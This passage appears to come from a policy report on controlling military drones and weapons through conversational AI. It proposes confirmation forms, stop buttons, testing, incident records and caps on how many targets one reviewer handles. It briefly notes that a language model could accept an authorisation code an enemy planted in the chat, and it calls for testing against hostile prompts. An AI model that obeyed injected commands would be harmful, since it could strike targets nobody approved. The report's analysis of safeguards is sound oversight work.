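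Freestone also wants training on common failures and enemy attacks, and suggests holding personnel responsible for misunderstandings so that they verify the output before acting. Being held responsible gives them a reason to check, but it doesn't give them the time or data they need to do so. In Skitka's experiment, telling students that they had to verify did not significantly help.

### The developers' condition

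General Donovan, one of the officials behind the Pentagon's orchestrator contest, said in the Defense Innovation Unit's announcement that a human using plain language to control a system must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why".

Evaluators could test whether an interface meets that condition by freezing a simulated mission at random moments, asking the operator what each vehicle is doing and why, and comparing the answers with the logs. If operators who used plain language answered better than those who used a good map display, the developers would have a strong reply to Freestone. The Pentagon has not published such a comparison. In November, according to Newsroom America, it said that the orchestrator "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations", but that statement does not establish how much the operator understands.

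Some of the developers' other aims make the condition harder to meet. According to Breaking Defense, the orchestrator would have to adapt its plan to new information without asking a person for instructions. Donovan also wants to attack at greater speed and tempo. An officer who understood the plan at take-off may not understand it after the orchestrator has revised it several times.

Supporters and critics of commanding military systems through conversational AI both want a person to make the important decisions. They disagree about whether plain language can be good enough for an order to attack. A commander could state the purpose in plain language and select the target by clicking on a map, which would keep most of the benefit of a conversational system.

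### Requirements that rise with the consequences

The scheme below applies stricter requirements as the possible harm increases. It is a synthesis rather than an official standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole. CSET recommends the same general approach for decision-support software and says commanders should decide when, where and in what context their forces may use the software. The times in the table are rough estimates.

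| Request | What the interface must provide | Mistake it should prevent | Added time | How it could become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Sources and their dates | Relying on an old or invented fact | Seconds to minutes | Nobody opens the sources |
| Recommendation | The underlying data and the rejected options | Missing a better option or a harmless explanation | Minutes | The list of rejected options is too long to read |
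| Movement order | A back brief | Sending the wrong vehicle, or sending it to the wrong place | A few seconds | The operator confirms from habit |
| Engagement | A fixed-format confirmation outside the conversation | Attacking something nobody approved | About 20 seconds, plus the usual legal and targeting checks | The software fills in the fields for the operator |

Any answer that goes into a target file should meet the requirements for recommendations, because an officer can easily treat it as advice. Those requirements partly replace a check that human staff provide. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in conventional planning many people with different expertise check each other's work, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached a decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the software to keep a readable record of its reasoning.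 That could help investigators, but explanations have not reliably helped people recognise wrong advice, so the commander also needs the original images and reports. Rejected options should be included because of Talbert's triage trap. Showing a few of the closest alternatives and a random sample of the rest would keep the list short.

A bill that Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced in July would add another check on recommended targets, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). For five years, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a commander or operator to verify each target with a second source that was not generated entirely by AI. This could expose made-up information in a language model's output. It might not have prevented the Minab strike,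 because people maintained the database that held the outdated record, so the record could have counted as the second source. The bill would work better if it also required the second source to be recent and independent of the first.

The back brief for a movement order comes from Freestone. An unarmed drone can set off while the operator reads the back brief, because the operator can still call it back. The drone should wait if the movement itself could do harm, for example by crossing a border or revealing where troops are hiding.

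Published proposals only partly support the requirement for engagements. Freestone recommends human sign-off and structured formats, and the U.S. House of Representatives bill would require the Pentagon to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. The synthesis adds the four fields (target, place, time limit and authority) and the rule that the confirmation must take place outside the conversation.

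A fictional engagement described by Strachan shows why the conversation is a poor place to authorise an attack. An order to a group of underwater drones ends with the authorisation code "RYAN ZERO-TWO-NINER", and one of the drones then attacks and explodes. The code helps to establish who gave the order, but not whether the officer and the drone mean the same target. If a language model handled the messages, it might also copy the code from an earlier order or accept one that an enemy had planted. A separate confirmation window, run by software without a language model, would ignore codes in the chat.

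### One strike request, field by field

A captain in an operations centre types, "Hit the launcher by the orchard before it moves. Use whatever is closest." The map shows two rocket launchers near the orchard, tracks 2217 and 2231. The captain has been watching 2231, but the model picks 2217 because it is closer to the orchard. It then drafts a command for an armed drone that is six minutes away.

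The captain can read the draft in the chat but cannot approve it there. A separate window opens with an empty target field, and the captain clicks on track 2231 on the map. Ordinary software compares this choice with the model's draft, finds that the track numbers differ, blocks the order and shows both launchers. After the captain corrects the draft and a major with engagement authority approves the strike, the window contains these entries:

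| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Track 2231, truck-mounted rocket launcher |
| Place | Grid 4471 8823; no attack more than 200 m from this point |
| Time limit | Release the weapon by 14:20, and only if the drone has been in contact within the previous 2 minutes |
| Authority | Major Ortiz, approval 31, for one small guided missile |

The captain confirms all four. Even with the form, Major Ortiz still has to look at recent images, get legal advice and weigh the expected harm to civilians before giving approval 31 under a personal login. The authority field names the weapon because the expected harm depends on which weapon is used. If the drone is carrying a larger missile, the approval does not apply.

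With limits on place and time, an approval to strike the launcher no longer applies once the launcher has driven into a village. At 40 km/h, it would leave the 200-metre circle in 18 seconds, and the drone would then need a new approval. In Just Security's example of the scattered tanks, the brigade launches its drone swarm 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detects the formation. If the approval had expired 15 minutes after the detection, the commander would have had to approve the attack again before the launch.

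The captain might take 20 seconds to fill in the form. The drone needs six minutes to arrive and can start flying in the meantime, so the form would delay the strike only if the drone arrived before the approval.

The form would lose most of its benefit if designers copied the model's values into it to save those seconds, because a captain who sees "Track 2217" already filled in may simply accept it. Even with an empty field, the form cannot catch a mistake that the captain and the model share. If both chose track 2231 and it is really a tractor, only someone who looks at a recent image is likely to notice.

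### When there are only seconds to act

Requiring an operator to verify a target before approving a launch is too slow for some air defence. A missile detected 18 km away and flying at 900 metres a second will arrive in 20 seconds. If the software takes 5 seconds to classify it, and the defenders have to launch an interceptor at least 10 seconds before impact, the operator has 5 seconds to decide. That is enough time to press a button but not to check a flight schedule or call another unit.

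Requiring human approval can do harm when operators have too little time for each decision. Suppose a system is about to fire at 1,000 objects, 10 of which are friendly aircraft. With 5 seconds per decision, operators stop one of the ten mistaken shots, but the delay lets three enemy missiles through. If each of those missiles kills as many people as a mistaken shot would, requiring approval causes more deaths than it prevents. If operators had a minute per decision and could stop six mistaken shots without letting any more missiles through, approval would clearly be worthwhile.

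When an attack leaves no time for judgement, people have to exercise it beforehand. A commander can limit automatic fire to a particular area and period, to objects above a certain speed, and to a maximum number of interceptors. The commander can also exclude the routes that airliners and returning aircraft use. Setting these limits should require the same fixed-format confirmation as an engagement, because they may decide many engagements. Without it, an officer who typed "Shoot down anything fast coming from the north" could approve an attack on their own side's jets.

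Automatic fire should also switch off after a set period, so that someone has to review the limits before turning it back on. People can still supervise between attacks. In 2003, eleven days passed between the Patriot missile system's two fatal mistakes, which was long enough to change settings, though not necessarily to find the cause.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill exempts missile defence and any other system designed to intercept weapons used against the United States or its forces. This seems too broad, because the Patriot would be exempt even when its crew had time to check an aircraft's identity. The exemption would be better based on how much time is left. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and the crew of the Vincennes had almost seven. A rule could require approval whenever the operator has at least a set number of seconds. The armed forces would have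 to choose that number by testing how long crews need to catch mistakes.

### Stopping an attack

The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, would require a way to intervene in or end an autonomous weapon's use of force. But the requirement applies only "when appropriate given system design", so a developer could argue that it does not cover a weapon with no radio link.

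The stop command should also not depend on a language model. If an officer types "stop" to a drone that is following a truck, the model could take it to mean stop following, stop attacking or stop moving. A dedicated button can always mean "do not release a weapon", and having it would not delay an attack. The main danger is that officers could rely on the button when jamming has disabled it, so crews should practise using it and measure how long each vehicle takes to acknowledge the command. Operators should also be able to give the stop command aloud, because a mistaken stop is usually less harmful than a mistaken strike, though not when a missile is approaching.

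Kelly's bill would require mechanisms for manual control when an enemy jams or disrupts a system. But nobody can take manual control of a drone that has lost its link, so the commander has to decide in advance what it should do. In the earlier example of the family who climbed into the truck, the drone lost contact at 10:02 and was due to strike at 10:06. An approval that lasted until 10:10 would still have allowed the strike, but the form's two-minute contact rule would have stopped it because the drone had been out of contact for four minutes.

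Under the contact rule, an enemy could protect a target by jamming the drone for the last two minutes of its flight. A commander might accept that drawback for a truck near a village but allow a much longer gap in contact for a warship at sea. If commanders always enter the longest gap the software allows, the rule will have no effect.

### Testing with operators and reworded orders

The U.S. Department of War says Directive 3000.09 already requires weapons to demonstrate reliable performance under realistic conditions. For a language interface, those conditions should include tired operators, radio noise and many wordings of the same order. Testers can check whether "hold at the bridge", "wait by the bridge" and "stay put when you reach the bridge" all produce the same tool call. Testers should also include orders that could refer to either of two targets, to check that the interface asks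 which one the operator means.

Showing that a system rarely makes mistakes takes a lot of testing. If it makes none in 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate under those conditions is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 error-free trials. Kelly's bill would require new tests after every significant software update, a heavy burden if suppliers replace their models every few months.

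Freestone proposes freezing the model once the Army starts using it, which keeps the test results relevant for longer. The paper also proposes limiting how much the model retains within a session. That could make commands worse, because a model that no longer has the previous sentence cannot determine what "it" refers to.

The Pentagon and the US intelligence agencies took a step towards better tests in March, when they asked companies for a common testing system that can simulate failing networks and hostile prompts, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026). The system would compare workload and performance when people work alone, when AI works alone and when they work together. The Air Force's planning experiments attempted the same comparison, which would show whether a person improves on the software's decisions.

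But testing can become a formality without enough staff to do it properly. The Senate's draft defence act assigns much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational testing office. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today.

### Records and near misses

Kelly's bill would require records of how a system selected its targets and what its operators did. A language interface should save its tool calls and the model version, along with the prompts, documents and outputs that would help investigators of the Minab strike. Saving these records takes almost no time during a strike. The main drawback is that an enemy who obtained the log would learn in detail what a force knew and planned.

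Incident records help prevent mistakes only if someone studies them. The U.S. Senate bill would create a central collection of incidents, modelled on aviation safety reporting. It would include cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if no attack followed. The confirmation form could supply many of these reports automatically, with the software recording a near miss whenever the operator's target differed from the model's. An armed force could then estimate how often its interface selects the wrong target before a fatal accident occurs.

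### How many targets one person can review

Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. This review will become a formality if each reviewer receives too many targets. Neither Kelly's bill nor the House bill limits that number, so the cap proposed here is part of this report's synthesis.

A cap would probably increase staffing needs more than it would slow targeting. Suppose a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing 1,000 targets, the number that US forces hit on the first day of the war with Iran, would take about 167 hours. Finishing in a day would require seven reviewers on duty at all times, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. That is about the size of the whole targeting cell that used Maven in the Army's exercises. Two separate reviews of each target would require 42 people, and finding that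 many qualified analysts could be hard.

The ten-minute figure is an assumption, and a reviewer can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. Commanders should therefore base the cap on how well reviewers catch errors. In exercises, trainers could hide known errors among the recommendations and reduce each reviewer's load until the reviewer catches an acceptable share of them. They should also count the correct recommendations that reviewers reject, because someone who rejects everything would catch every error.

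### The argument from speed

The most serious objection to all these requirements is that an opponent might not follow them. Senators Coons and Reed warn in the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026) that the United States could lose a decisive military advantage if it fields AI more slowly than China and Russia. In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

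Coons and Reed support rules on human oversight, writing that "speed must be matched with care". The case for such rules is strongest when a check takes little time compared with the rest of the attack. Twenty seconds of confirmation matters little if a drone needs six minutes to arrive. A strike on the wrong target also wastes a weapon and leaves the launcher it was meant to hit free to fire. An opponent who skips the checks may attack sooner but will make more of these mistakes.

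These replies are weaker in a large battle. If 200 drones each need a 20-second confirmation, one operator would take about 67 minutes to approve them all. The force could use more operators, or let one confirmation cover a particular group of targets, which Directive 3000.09 allows. Approving a group is faster, but the operator looks less closely at each target. That may be reasonable for a column of tanks in open desert, but much less so for vehicles in a town.

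The checks may also outlast the weaknesses they address. Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it will be hard to loosen restrictions in time as AI improves. The House bill deals with this by ending its second-source requirement after five years, whether or not the software has become reliable. It would be safer to relax a check when tests with operators show that removing it does not increase mistaken attacks.

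There is little public evidence on how much time such checks would take in combat. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require the Pentagon to report, within a year, how far its rules had prevented or delayed the use of force. That report would be more useful if it also counted the mistakes the rules had caught. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include safeguards in the 2027 defence act.
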